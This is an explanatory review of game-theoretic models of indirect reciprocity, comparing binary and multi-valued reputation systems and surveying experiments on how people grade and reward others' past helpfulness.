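# Binary and multi-valued reputation in models of indirect reciprocity

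## What is indirect reciprocity, and what does a reputation do in it?

Indirect reciprocity is a form of cooperation that rests on reputation. One person helps another, a third person sees or hears about it, and that third person or yet another person later rewards the helper. In direct reciprocity, the recipient returns the favor. The biologist Richard Alexander drew this distinction in two books, published in 1979 and 1987, and *The basis of morality* (Sigmund, 2013) traces how a family of mathematical models grew out of it. Researchers use these models to explain why people help strangers they will probably never meet again. Sigmund notes that people in experiments often become more than twice as willing to help once they know others will hear of their decision.

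In these models, a reputation gives a potential helper information about someone they have never dealt with. It also gives people a reason to help when nothing else in the encounter does. A very small game illustrates both functions.

### The donation game

Two people meet at random. One of them, the donor, may pay a cost c to give the other, the recipient, a larger benefit b. Giving is cooperation (C) and refusing is defection (D). The recipient makes no decision. *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) uses b = 5 and c = 1 in some of its simulations. With these values, the donor in a single encounter earns 1 more by refusing, whoever the recipient is. But a person who is donor half the time and recipient half the time earns an average of 2 per round if everyone gives, and nothing if everyone refuses. The models usually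 assume a large population with random pairing, so the same two people practically never meet again and a donor can't count on the recipient to return the favor.

Now each player also has a reputation, which for the moment can only be good or bad. Ana is the donor, Ben is the recipient, and both have good reputations. Ana follows the simplest conditional policy, which is to help good people and refuse bad ones (modelers call such a player a discriminator). She helps Ben, which lowers her payoff by 1 and raises his by 5. An observer judges that helping Ben was good and tells everyone that Ana is good. Some rounds later a stranger, Dev, is the donor and Ana is the recipient. Dev sees that her reputation is good and helps her, so she gains 5. If Ana had refused Ben, she would have kept the 1, but her reputation would have become bad and Dev would have given her nothing.

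*Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) calculates the long-run advantage of a good reputation over a bad one. In the simple case, everyone discriminates and observers ignore the donor's previous reputation. Ana is equally likely to be the recipient or the donor in her next game. If she is the recipient, a good reputation brings her b more than a bad one would, and she keeps it afterward. If she is the donor, her new act replaces her old reputation and the advantage ends. The value v of a good reputation therefore satisfies v = ½(b + v), which gives v = b. That is the value of one gift, here 5, compared with a cost of 1 for earning the reputation. A good reputation is worth more when a bad one is harder to shed.

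Indirect reciprocity works only if information about people's past behavior spreads. In a basic version that Sigmund describes, a donor knows the recipient's record with probability q and otherwise helps. Someone who never helps then gets b(1 − q), while people who help one another get b − c, so helping gives the higher payoff only if q is larger than c/b. With the numbers above, donors must know the records of more than one recipient in five.

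### Rules for acting and rules for judging

The models separate what Ana did from how the observer judged it. An action rule determines whether a donor cooperates, based on the recipient's reputation and sometimes the donor's own. An assessment rule determines the donor's new reputation. Together, the two rules make up a social norm.

Norms differ in how much an observer has to know to judge a donor. Under a first-order norm, the observer needs to know only whether the donor helped. Second-order norms add the recipient's reputation, and third-order norms also add the donor's reputation before the act.

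People also make mistakes. In an execution error, someone who means to help fails to do so, perhaps for lack of money or time. Most models leave out the opposite error, helping by accident. In an assessment error, the observer records the opposite of what the assessment rule prescribes. In *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*, Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026) set both error rates at 2% for their main results, a typical choice. Much of the theory depends on these errors. Without them, a population of discriminators that starts out good stays good, so nobody has occasion to refuse anyone, and it makes no difference how the norm deals with bad people.

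Under public assessment, everyone shares the same opinion of each person, as if one observer judged that person and told everyone else. Under private assessment, each observer has their own opinion, so Dev may think Ana is good while Ben thinks she is bad. The classic results and the rest of this section assume public assessment.

A norm is evolutionarily stable if its followers earn more than any rare deviant, so that deviants cannot spread. Under public assessment, a deviant can change only how she acts, because the community decides how to judge her. The norm is therefore stable if the action it prescribes gives the donor the highest payoff in every situation she can face, counting both the immediate cost and the later value of her reputation. This test applies to a norm that is already common, and explaining how a norm becomes common is often harder. *The evolution of conditional moral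 assessment in indirect reciprocity* (Sasaki, Okada and Nakai, 2017) compares the four best-known assessment rules and finds that, under each of them, discriminators cannot take over a population of defectors while their share is below c/b, which is a fifth in the running example.

### Four ways to judge dealings with a bad recipient

Those four rules are image scoring, simple standing, stern judging and shunning. Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, compare them roughly as follows, where each entry is the donor's new reputation.

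| Assessment rule | Helps a good recipient (C) | Refuses a good recipient (D) | Helps a bad recipient (C) | Refuses a bad recipient (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad | good | bad |
| Simple standing | good | bad | good | good |
| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |

The first two columns are the same in every row. The rules differ only in how they judge acts toward bad recipients. There are two such acts, and each can be judged in two ways, so the four rows cover every combination. *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* (2026) therefore represents each rule as a pair of zeros and ones.

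Image scoring is the only first-order rule in the table. Under it, cooperation always improves a reputation and defection always worsens it. Its first versions used a scale of many values. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) named stern judging in *Stern-Judging*, where they found that it won out in an evolutionary model where groups competed as well as individuals. They attributed its success to its lack of ambiguity, since in every situation one choice is right and the other is wrong.

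### Why image scoring fails with two reputations

Image scoring penalizes discriminators for refusing to help someone with a bad reputation. Suppose Ana, who is good, is the donor and Bo, who is bad, is the recipient. Ana follows her action rule and refuses, which saves her 1. The observer considers only the act, so he marks her bad, and she loses a good reputation worth 5. Helping Bo would have reduced her payoff by 1 but kept her reputation good, so refusing leaves her 4 worse off. Later donors don't make up for this loss, because her record is the same as that of someone who refused a good person out of greed.

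So a player who helps everybody does better than a discriminator, and unconditional helpers spread. As they do, donors refuse help less and less often. A defector in such a population receives 5 whenever he is the recipient and gives up nothing when he is the donor, so defectors spread too. Sigmund describes the same sequence, in which discrimination keeps exploiters out but, under this rule, lowers the discriminator's own payoff.

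A milder penalty would not repair this, as the stability condition of Glynatsi and colleagues shows. Let d be the amount by which helping, compared with refusing, raises the donor's chance of coming out good. Helping is the better choice if d × v is greater than c, and refusing is better if it is smaller. A discriminator needs the first inequality to hold toward good recipients and the second toward bad ones. But a first-order rule takes no account of the recipient, so d is the same in both cases, and helping is the better choice toward everyone or toward no one unless d × v exactly equals c. A community can reach that equality by forgiving refusals just often enough (four times in five if b = 5, c = 1 and observers make no errors). Schmid, Shati and colleagues (2021), in *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*, call this variant generous scoring. Under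 it every way of behaving earns the same, so followers of the norm have no advantage over deviants, who can spread by drift. With two reputations, then, no first-order assessment rule makes discriminating evolutionarily stable.

There is a second fault, which would remain even if everyone went on discriminating out of sheer principle. Whoever refuses a bad person becomes bad, and whoever refuses *that* person becomes bad too. Sasaki and colleagues describe a bad image under this rule as contagious and call the result the scoring dilemma. It is easy to put a number on it. Let h be the share of good people among discriminators, and let observers err with probability μ. A donor comes out good either by meeting a good recipient and being seen correctly, or by meeting a bad one and profiting from an observer's mistake, so h settles where

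h = (1 − μ)h + μ(1 − h).

The solution is h = ½ for any μ above zero, so even one mistake in a million eventually leaves half the population with a bad reputation. Execution errors reduce the good share further. When both kinds of error occur at a rate of 2 in 100, only about a third of the population remains good.

If the only errors are in assessment and they occur 2% of the time, a discriminator gains 5 in half of her turns as a recipient and loses 1 in half of her turns as a donor, so she nets 2 on average from one turn in each role. Someone who helps everybody has a good reputation 98% of the time and nets 3.9. Given this gap, it is unsurprising that Panchanathan and Boyd, in *A tale of two defectors* (2003), found that image scoring could not support indirect reciprocity once they added errors to the model.

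### Justified defection

Changing the verdict in the last column of the table fixes this. If observers let a good donor keep her reputation when she refuses a bad recipient, Ana can refuse Bo, save 1 and stay good. This is called justified defection, though some works, including *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), call it justified punishment. Simple standing and stern judging both allow it.

In the stability condition, the gain from helping now depends on the recipient. If the recipient is good, helping earns the donor a good reputation and refusing earns her a bad one, so she gains 5 by giving up 1. If the recipient is bad, simple standing gives her a good reputation either way, so by helping she would give up 1 and gain nothing. Under stern judging, she would also lose her good reputation. The donor therefore does better by helping good recipients and by refusing bad ones, two conditions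 that can never both hold under image scoring.

Bad reputations also stop spreading. A discriminator now stays good whomever she meets, barring errors, so with assessment errors of 2 in 100, 98% of people are good. She earns 3.92 for one turn in each role. Someone who helps everybody earns 3.90 under simple standing and 3.80 under stern judging, and someone who never helps earns about 0.2 under either. The discriminator's advantage over unconditional helpers is therefore small under simple standing and larger under stern judging. Glynatsi and colleagues found the same pattern more generally. The two rules are stable over exactly the same range of costs, benefits and error rates, but deviating lowers a player's payoff more under stern judging, and they suggest that this is why stern judging tends to win in evolutionary simulations.

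Under Shunning, donors have the right incentives, but the level of cooperation is still poor. A donor who faces a bad recipient gets a bad reputation whatever she does, so she may as well refuse and keep her 1. Discriminating is therefore stable. But her reputation suffers just as it would under image scoring, so the same equation for h applies and half the population ends up bad.

If defection can be justified, an observer must know Bo's reputation to judge Ana for refusing him. Whether Bo deserved that reputation depends on whom he refused earlier, what reputations they had, and so on. Sigmund doubts that people ordinarily know this much about one another. The models avoid this regress by assuming public assessment, in which Bo's current label sums up his whole history and everybody can read it.

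### The leading eight

With only two reputations, there are few enough possible norms to test them all, rather than rely on good guesses such as simple standing and stern judging. An action rule prescribes C or D for each of the four combinations of donor's and recipient's reputation, so there are 2⁴ = 16 action rules. An assessment rule up to third order prescribes good or bad for each of those four combinations and each of the two acts, so there are 2⁸ = 256 assessment rules. In *How should we define goodness?* (2004), Ohtsuki and Iwasa tested all 4,096 pairs under public assessment, with errors both in carrying out help and in reporting it. They found eight pairs that were evolutionarily stable and kept cooperation high, now called the leading eight.

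The eight have four properties in common.

- Cooperation is maintained: good donors help good recipients and stay good.
- Defectors are identified: anyone who refuses a good recipient becomes bad.
- Punishment is justified: a good donor who refuses a bad recipient stays good.
- Apology meets forgiveness: a bad donor who helps a good recipient becomes good again at once.

Ohtsuki and Iwasa (2006), in *The leading eight*, describe successful norms as nice, retaliatory, apologetic and forgiving. These four properties determine five of the eight entries in the assessment rule. The three open entries are the verdict on a good donor who helps a bad recipient, and the verdicts on a bad donor who helps or refuses a bad recipient. Each verdict can be good or bad, which gives eight possible rules. Under each rule, two bad people should help each other only if helping restores a good reputation and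 refusing does not. None of the eight is a first-order norm. Simple standing and stern judging are second-order, and the other six are third-order.

Besides the leading eight, Glynatsi and colleagues list sixteen other norms that can be stable, the "secondary sixteen". Under these norms, a bad donor regains a good reputation by *refusing* to help a good recipient. A bad reputation then does less harm, because the donor can recover without incurring the cost c, and a good reputation is worth only b − c. These norms therefore need b to be more than twice c, so they would be stable with b = 5 and c = 1.

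The stability of the leading eight depends on how reputations are assessed and which game is played. Hilbe and colleagues found that most of the eight stop being stable when assessment is private and observers make mistakes. Peña and colleagues kept public assessment and two reputations but let observers take both players' actions into account, which gives 1,048,576 norms, and tested these across the whole range of two-person cooperation problems. All of the leading eight remained stable in every prisoner's dilemma, the class that includes the donation game. In other games, only stern judging and a third-order norm called consistent standing did well. Under both, observers call a donor good exactly when she does what the action rule prescribes. Simple standing is more lenient, since a donor who helps a bad recipient keeps her good reputation even though the action rule prescribes refusal.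 In a stag hunt, a game in which each player does best by matching the other's choice, that leniency lets unconditional cooperators invade.

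## Why do models use only good and bad, and what does that leave out?

The leading eight sort everyone into good and bad, but this line of research began with a finer scale. *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) reports simulations of players whose reputations were whole numbers from −5 to +5. Its mathematical analysis allowed only two values, as most models have since.

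### Eleven scores in the simulations, two in the equations

Each simulated generation had 100 players, who all started with a score of 0. Helping raised a donor's score by one and refusing lowered it by one. Each player had a fixed threshold k between −5 and +6 and helped any recipient whose score was at least k. A player with k = −5 helped everyone, and a player with k = +6 helped no one, since no score could go that high. Nowak and Sigmund set b = 1 and c = 0.1 and drew 125 random pairs per generation, so players averaged 2.5 encounters each. Players then left offspring in proportion to their payoffs, and the offspring inherited their thresholds. Starting from a random mix of thresholds, k = 0, the strictest threshold at which a player still helps newcomers, took over the whole population within 166 generations.

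Cooperation was less secure when offspring could mutate, with one in a thousand taking a random threshold. Populations of discriminators drifted toward thresholds of −4 and −5, at which players help almost everyone. Defectors then invaded, strict discriminators replaced them, and the cycle repeated. Cooperation also depended on how much of the group saw each act. With about ten random onlookers per act, cooperative thresholds (0 or lower) averaged a share of 90% in groups of 20, but only 18% in groups of 100.

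For the equations, Nowak and Sigmund reduced the scale to 1 for a player who had helped when last a donor and 0 for one who had refused. This let them write down how the shares of good and bad players change from round to round and solve for the result, which gave the condition q > c/b. They also found that discriminators can hold out against defectors only if a generation lasts more than (bq + c)/(bq − c) rounds on average, which is only about 1.2 with the payoffs of the simulation and full information. In the second of the two papers, the values are written as G and B, and the equations reproduce some of the cycling in the simulations. This gave the simplification some support, although players could not make mistakes in either model.

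In the first paper, Nowak and Sigmund considered a case where scores can be any whole number, everyone uses k = 0, and some players start below zero. They found that cooperation can spread to everyone only if no more than about 73.8% of players start below zero, a number they had to find by computer. With two values, one line of algebra shows that the share of good players never changes without errors, because a discriminator comes out good exactly when her recipient is good. A model with two values therefore leaves out the way a population with a long scale can climb back to full cooperation from a poor start.

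### How two values became the standard

Tanabe, Suzuki and Masuda write in *Indirect Reciprocity with Trinary Reputations* (2018) that most theorists settled on good and bad because two values keep the mathematics manageable and because the 1998 papers probably set an example. The repair of image scoring also encouraged the use of two values, since it drew on the economist Robert Sugden's idea of good standing, which a person either has or lacks. Ohtsuki and Iwasa's search then produced eight named norms that became the standard for comparison, and later researchers mostly varied other things, such as who observes an act or how often observers err. Some modelers kept longer scales, but Tanabe and colleagues note that none had examined how the number of values affects cooperation.

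Two values are still the norm in 2026. Peña and colleagues use them "as in most models of indirect reciprocity" and vary the game. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the pair with a group whose members contribute to a common pool, but each member is still good or bad. Players respond to how many of the others are good, so reputation is in a sense graded at the level of the group. *Stereotyping by strategy standing diversifies cooperation patterns in indirect reciprocity* (2026), from the same research group, also uses two labels, but lets some donors go by the general reputation of the population instead of the recipient's own. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps good and bad but replaces evolution with reinforcement learning, in which each agent adjusts its behavior to its own rewards.

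Some models use a numerical reputation instead. In *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation* (2026), reputation has a threshold at the middle of its range. Four different ranges gave the same pattern, as expected, because the model measures reputation relative to the width of the range. In *Performance appraisal promotes cooperation in spatial public goods games* (2026), neighbors score each player every round, and a player whose reputation is above the population's average gets a larger payoff. In both models, reputation adds directly to a player's success. In the donation game, reputation benefits a player only if somebody decides to help, and almost all models of that game use only good and bad.

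### The case for two values

A donor can only help or refuse, so she has to convert the recipient's score into one of two acts, however fine the scale. The obvious way to do this is with a threshold. A donor with a threshold of k = 0 treats recipients at +1 and +5 the same, which is one reason to record only whether a recipient is good or bad.

This argument is sound, but it covers only how donors use a score at a given moment, and scores change. The recipient at +5 can refuse five people and still get help from our player, whereas the one at +1 can refuse only one. Donors with different thresholds would also treat the two recipients differently. So one bit may not be enough to record a recipient's reputation, even though it is enough for a donor to decide whether to help.

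A better reason is that models with two values are easier to solve. With two values, the share of good people describes the whole population, and the equation for that share usually has a single solution that a modeler can write down. Tanabe and colleagues added a third value and got an equation with up to three solutions. They had to check by computer that each of their 512 combinations of action rule and assessment rule led to only one outcome. Some populations that mixed two action rules had two possible outcomes, one with a great deal of cooperation and one with almost none.

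The most practical reason for using only two reputations is that researchers can test every norm up to a given order. Murase, Kim and Baek (2022), in *Social norms in indirect reciprocity with ternary reputations*, worked out how fast this becomes impossible as the number of reputations grows. Let k now be the number of possible reputations, not a threshold. A donor and a recipient can meet in k² combinations of reputations. A third-order assessment rule assigns one of k new reputations for each pairing of a combination with one of the two acts, so there are k^(2k²) such rules. An action rule assigns one of two acts to each combination, so there are 2^(k²) action rules. A norm combines one rule of each kind, so there are (2k²)^(k²) norms.

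Many of these norms are copies of one another. If people everywhere swapped the words "good" and "bad", nobody's behavior would change. There are k! ways to rearrange k names, so the number of really different norms is about

(2k²)^(k²) / k!

| Reputation values | Assessment rules | Action rules | Different norms (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 256 | 16 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 387 million | 512 | 33 billion |
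| 4 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 65,536 | 5 × 10²² |
| 5 | 8.9 × 10³⁴ | 34 million | 2.5 × 10⁴⁰ |

The formula gives 4,096/2 = 2,048 norms for two values. The exact number is 2,080, because 64 of the 4,096 norms are their own mirror image and have no copy to discard. The formula gives 18⁹/6, or about 33.06 billion, for three values, and Murase and colleagues tested 33,061,685,760 norms on a supercomputer. For four values it gives 32¹⁶/24. A computer that tested all the three-valued norms in an hour would need about 170 million years for the four-valued ones, even if each test took no longer. With the eleven scores used in the 1998 simulations, the number of norms has 281 digits.

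Peña and colleagues could let observers consider an additional fact, the other player's action, because this multiplies the number of norms by only 256, whereas a third reputation value multiplies it by about 16 million. This difference largely explains why researchers have added players, games and kinds of information before adding values. The small number of norms with two values also explains why researchers give the leading eight such authority, since Ohtsuki and Iwasa could say that nothing else in their space did as well.

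### The case against

Under a binary first-order rule, only the last act counts, so someone who has helped ninety-nine people and then refuses one has the same reputation as someone who has never helped anybody. Sigmund (2015), in *Moral assessment and moral hazard in indirect reciprocity*, calls such a short memory an "obvious weakness" of the models. Second-order rules do not lengthen this memory, and third-order rules add only the donor's previous label, which is still a single good or bad. By contrast, the online marketplace eBay, which Sigmund gives as an example, pools customers' ratings of a trader over six months.

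Errors do more harm when memory is short. In the running example, if an observer misreads one of Ana's acts, she loses 5 on average before she can act again and restore her reputation. If she instead had a score of +3 and donors helped anyone at 0 or above, the same mistake would lower her score to +2, and donors would still help her.

Sigmund points out that if a person who has cooperated for years refuses to help someone, observers may well assume that the recipient deserved it, even if they know nothing about the recipient. Justified defection works only if observers know the recipient's reputation, so a longer memory might achieve part of the same effect without that information.

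But a high score protects cheats as well as the unlucky. Ana at +3 could refuse three deserving people in a row, save 3, and still receive help. Nowak and Sigmund saw this happen when they let donors take their own scores into account. The most common strategy was to help recipients with a score of at least 0, but only while one's own score was below 1. Such a player helps at 0, rises to 1, refuses the next recipient and drops back to 0. Only 55% of encounters ended in help. When only some people saw each act, the most common strategy was to keep helping until one's own score reached 4, presumably because players could no longer count on every good deed being noticed. Under the leading eight, nobody can build up a score and then refuse deserving people safely, since a good person who refuses a good recipient becomes bad at once. Two-valued models therefore leave out both the protection a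 high score gives against bad luck and the temptation to exploit it, and it isn't obvious in advance which matters more.

The most important objection for the theory is that some lessons of the binary models may result from the simplification itself, as Murase and colleagues warn. One such finding is that no first-order rule can make discrimination stable. With two values, an observer who sees Ana refuse to help Bo can only group her with those who always help or with those who never do. The proof no longer applies if there is a value in between, and Tanabe and colleagues found that image scoring can sustain cooperation with three values. Ohtsuki and Iwasa's exhaustive search was also limited to norms with two labels, and only up to third order, so it could not have found a norm that needs an extra label.

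*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) studied AI agents, built on language models, that gossiped about one another in ordinary sentences. When the researchers replaced the gossip with a one or a zero, cooperation fell sharply unless the agents had been told which digit was the good one, and several models did worse even then. This provides little evidence about whether five grades would beat two, because a sentence of gossip can explain why someone acted as they did as well as give a verdict.

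### Three things that "more values" can mean

Some alternatives to the binary model add labels beyond good and bad, some keep a longer record, and some let reputation vary continuously. Each approach drops a different assumption of the binary model.

Some models add labels without ranking them. Murase and colleagues use G, N and B, for good, neutral and bad, but a norm may treat N as worse than B, or as a status with its own duties that is neither better nor worse. As in two-label models, observers look up the donor's new label in a table after each act, and help is all or nothing. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (2025) includes a simple case of a label outside the ranking, "unknown", which applies when a donor doesn't know the recipient's reputation. This label is not halfway between good and bad, so the action rule needs a separate instruction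 for it. A community can reach full cooperation only if donors help unknown recipients as well as good ones.

**A score can store more of the past.** This approach drops the assumption that the latest act alone determines a reputation. The values have an order, and each new verdict moves a person up or down from their current position. The 1998 simulations used a score of this kind, and so does the model of Tanabe and colleagues, although its three values are also called G, N and B. Their observers only approve or disapprove. In the basic version, approval moves the donor one step up and disapproval one step down, so N usually means that a person's recent record is mixed. Three-step scores like this are a very small subset of the norms with three labels. Tanabe and colleagues had 512 combinations to examine, compared with 33 billion for Murase and colleagues.

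Lee, Murase and Baek (2021), in *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity*, let a reputation be any number from 0 to 1. They do the same with help, so a donor can give 0.6 of the full amount. They point out that some acts are neither clearly cooperation nor clearly defection. Their model drops the assumption that judgments and acts are all or nothing. The threshold argument for two values then no longer applies, because a donor who can give a little more or a little less can respond to any difference in reputation. But the model also allows infinitely many norms, and Lee and colleagues could examine only small departures from an established one. They leave open what a very different norm would do.

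A result about one of these changes may not apply to the others. For example, if a longer memory makes image scoring work, a continuous scale might not do the same if each new act still overwrites the last.

### Telling a richer norm from a relabeled one

Adding a reputation value to a model does not guarantee that the value has any effect. Suppose a community follows stern judging but has two kinds of good reputation, gold for those who help a good person and silver for those who refuse to help a bad one. Everyone helps gold and silver recipients alike, and observers judge acts toward them alike. This norm has three reputations, but merging gold and silver would give ordinary stern judging without changing what any donor does.

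This suggests a general test, which is to fuse two labels and see whether anyone's behavior changes. It won't change if three conditions hold:

- Donors treat recipients with either label the same way.
- Donors who have either label act the same way themselves.
- Exchanging one label for the other, in the donor or the recipient, never changes an observer's verdict, except perhaps from one of the two fused labels to the other.

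If a three-valued norm meets these conditions for some pair of labels, it is equivalent to a binary norm, and the binary theory's results for that norm still hold.

Suppose a score has the steps 2, 1 and 0, and donors help anyone at 2 or 1. The first condition holds for 2 and 1, and the threshold argument covers only that condition. The third condition fails, because a donor at 2 who refuses a deserving person falls to 1 and still receives help, while a donor at 1 who does the same falls to 0 and doesn't. If we call both donors good, no single rule for refusals by good donors fits both cases. The middle step records that a person has already used the one refusal she can make without losing help.

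In practice, a norm can also behave like a binary one without passing the test exactly, because two labels may differ in the table only in situations that almost never arise. Suppose people acquire a label only by mistake and lose it at their next act. With one error per thousand acts, two people who both have that label meet about once in a million encounters, so the norm's rule for that meeting has almost no effect on how much people cooperate. Murase and colleagues found both exact and near copies of the leading eight among their successful three-valued norms. Tanabe and colleagues used a looser version of the test, comparing only observers' verdicts, to recognize familiar binary rules in their results.

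## Do people judge one another in grades?

A third label or a longer score matters outside a model only if people use it in forming opinions or in deciding how to treat others. Opinion is graded if an observer may think fairly well of one person and very well of another. Treatment is graded if a donor may help some people more, or more often, than others according to how well she thinks of them. Graded opinion does not guarantee graded treatment, since an employer can rank ten applicants and still hire one and turn away the other nine. Researchers have studied opinion by asking people to rate characters in short stories, and treatment mostly by watching people decide whether to give money to strangers.

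### Opinions that move one step at a time

Yamamoto, Okada and Suzuki (2025) studied what information people use when they judge someone and how finely they grade the result in *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity*. They collected 1,850 responses through a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Each respondent read one story in which a restaurant worker asks a colleague to take over a night shift and the colleague agrees or refuses. Each of the two workers had a good, bad or neutral reputation. A good worker is always willing to cover for others, and a bad one rarely agrees to. The story gave no information about a neutral worker, and respondents did take this as neutral. Combining the colleague's two possible responses with the three possible reputations for each worker produced 18 versions, and about 100 people read each.

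Respondents then rated how reliable, likable and approachable the colleague seemed, each on a five-point scale. The researchers added up the three ratings and compared the distributions of the totals across the 18 versions. The versions fell into three clusters, with totals concentrated at the favorable end, at the unfavorable end or around the middle. If these clusters stand for good, bad and neutral, the verdicts were as follows.

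| Donor's earlier reputation | Helps anyone | Refuses a bad recipient | Refuses a neutral recipient | Refuses a good recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | good | good | neutral | neutral |
| Neutral | good | neutral | bad | bad |
| Bad | neutral | bad | bad | bad |

Yamamoto and colleagues call the norm in the table "gradating". Throughout the table, helping raises the donor's reputation by one step and refusing lowers it by one step, except that refusing a bad recipient leaves it unchanged. With only two labels, this would be the assessment rule of L1, one of the third-order norms among the leading eight. With three labels, it differs from all eight in two ways. A good donor who refuses a good recipient falls only to neutral instead of bad, and a bad donor who helps a good recipient rises only to neutral instead of good.

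The one-step pattern is good evidence that a single act does not erase what people thought before. The finding of three reputations depends more on the study's design, because the stories contained only three and respondents could not treat a very good donor differently from a fairly good one. Their combined ratings could take 13 values, which the researchers reduced to three by sorting whole distributions rather than individual answers. They acknowledge that this loses detail and that a five-point scale can't show whether a good worker's reputation rises further after helping again.

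The wording of the questions probably also made the change look more gradual. Respondents read that everyone in the restaurant, "including you", likes the good worker very much, and were then asked whether they liked her. Her earlier reputation would raise their answers even if they thought her refusal was as bad as anyone else's. This matters less than it might seem, because a reputation is an opinion of a person, and a model with a running score assumes this kind of carryover. But each respondent judged only one version, so the table combines different people's judgments, and there may be no one respondent who would have given this pattern of answers across all 18 cells.

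### Is the middle a real opinion?

An average near the middle may come from people who disagree. If half the respondents follow simple standing and praise the refusal of a bad recipient, while the other half follow image scoring and condemn it, the mean is neutral even though no respondent is. *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity* (Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani, 2020), an earlier paper by two of the three authors and another colleague, reports three experiments with 200 new participants in each. One used the restaurant story, another a neighbor asking for personal advice, and the last an abstract giving game in which the recipient had donated in all or none of the past five rounds. Here each participant judged all four combinations of helping or refusing a good or bad recipient.

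The ratings ran from 3 to 15, with a midpoint of 9. People who refused to help a bad recipient received a median rating of 9 in all three experiments. The middle half of their ratings lay between 9 and 11 in the restaurant, 9 and 10 in the neighborhood, and 8 and 10 in the giving game. These ratings had a single peak, whereas two camps of raters would have produced two. The median rating for refusing a good recipient was lower, at 6, 6 and 8 respectively. For helping a bad recipient it was 12, 12 and 11, nearly as high as for helping a good one.

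This is the strongest evidence that individuals hold an opinion between good and bad, and it concerns justified defection, which observers must approve of for the binary theory to work. The meaning of a middle score is less certain. Because the score is the sum of three answers, someone who found the refuser reliable but unsympathetic could also give a 9. The authors leave open whether participants were withholding judgment or did not know what to think. Withholding judgment leaves the earlier reputation in place, which fits the 2025 table, where refusing a bad recipient does not change the refuser's reputation.

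### Giving as the record improves

In the laboratory games, donors see a partner's record and decide whether to pay for a gift. The researchers mostly wanted to know whether people reward a good record at all, and the records they showed donors ranged from one past act to all of them.

In *Cooperation among strangers with limited information about reputation*, Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2005) showed donors only the recipient's last act. The 192 participants, all students at Penn State University, played 14 rounds and never met the same partner twice. A gift was worth $1.25 to the recipient and cost the donor $0.25 in some sessions and $0.75 in others. Donors gave to 71.1% of recipients who had given last time and to 37.4% of those who had not. Because donors saw only one act, the experiment could not test whether giving rises gradually with the number of good acts in a recipient's record.

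In some sessions, however, donors also learned whether the recipient's own last partner had been a giver, and intermediate rates of giving appeared. When gifts were cheap, 91% of donors gave to someone who had given to a giver, 75% to someone who had refused a non-giver, 66% to someone who had given to a non-giver and 50% to someone who had refused a giver. When gifts were expensive, the rates in the same order were 80%, 32%, 49% and 29%. So people who know the context of an act may treat the person who did it in more than two ways, even without being shown a score. The evidence is thin, though, because the difference between the two kinds of giver only approached statistical significance and the difference between the two kinds of refuser did not come close.

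In *Reputation-based cooperation* (2016), Swakman, Molleman and colleagues showed players the recipient's last three acts, in random order. The 160 participants played 100 rounds in groups of ten, and helping cost 200 points and gave the recipient 250. The most common type of player responded only to the recipient's record. These players helped 4% of the time when the recipient had refused three times and 81% of the time when the recipient had helped three times.

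Some donors could also look up what a recipient had known when making one of those three decisions. They did so most often when the record was mixed, and they asked mainly about refusals. Swakman and colleagues describe this information as a tie-breaker. Donors who used it helped people who had refused a defector much more often than people who had refused a cooperator. This can be consistent with the neutral ratings in Japan, because a refusal that leaves a reputation unchanged is still better than one that lowers it.

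Engelmann and Fischbacher (2009), in *Indirect reciprocity and strategic reputation building in an experimental helping game*, ran five sessions in Zurich with 16 students each. The game lasted 80 rounds, and each gift took 6 points from the donor and gave the recipient 15. Donors could see each student's last five acts in only one half of the game, so the researchers could compare giving with and without a reputation to protect.

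They list the average earnings for players with each visible record, from which we can calculate how often those players received help. Each player was a donor half the time and a recipient half the time. If she helped in s of her last five turns as a donor and received help with probability h, she earned ½(15h − 6s/5) points per round on average. Solving for h gives the middle column.

| Helpful acts in the last five | How often others helped her | Net points per round |
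|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.57 |
| 2 | 30% | 1.03 |
| 3 | 43% | 1.39 |
| 4 | 64% | 2.42 |
| 5 | 66% | 1.92 |

Help rose by a similar amount with each of the first three good acts, a little more with the fourth and hardly at all with the fifth. The first row deserves little weight because donors met someone with a score of 0 only 13 times, and 12 of those meetings involved the same person. In the 2008 working paper, Engelmann and Fischbacher describe a different curve for donors whose own record was hidden. These donors never helped anyone with a score of 0 or 1 and helped fewer than 10% of those with a 2. Help then rose with every further good act, so this curve looks more like a threshold at a majority of good acts, with a slope above it.

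Two well-known games in which donors saw long records provide less evidence about how helping changes with the recipient's record. Claus Wedekind and Manfred Milinski ran the first experiment of this kind in 2000. According to the review *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, eight groups of ten Swiss students each played six rounds as donor and six as receiver. A gift cost the donor 2 francs and gave the receiver 4, and donors saw every choice the receiver had made so far. The people who received help had better records on average than those who did not, but this would be true whether helping rose steadily with the record or jumped at a threshold. In *Social status and group norms* (2006), Ingrid Seinen and Arthur Schram showed donors the recipient's last six choices. Many donors responded to the recipient's record, and a substantial number also responded to their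 own, which makes it hard to tell whether they were rewarding the recipient or trying to improve their own score.

### What a rising average can hide

The percentages in the table could come from donors who each divide people only into those who deserve help and those who don't. Suppose that, of every 100 donors in Zurich, 16 helped anyone with at least one good act in five, 14 required at least two, 13 at least three, 21 at least four and 2 a perfect record, while 34 never helped. This population would produce exactly the percentages in the table. The players in Nowak and Sigmund's 1998 simulations also divided people in this way.

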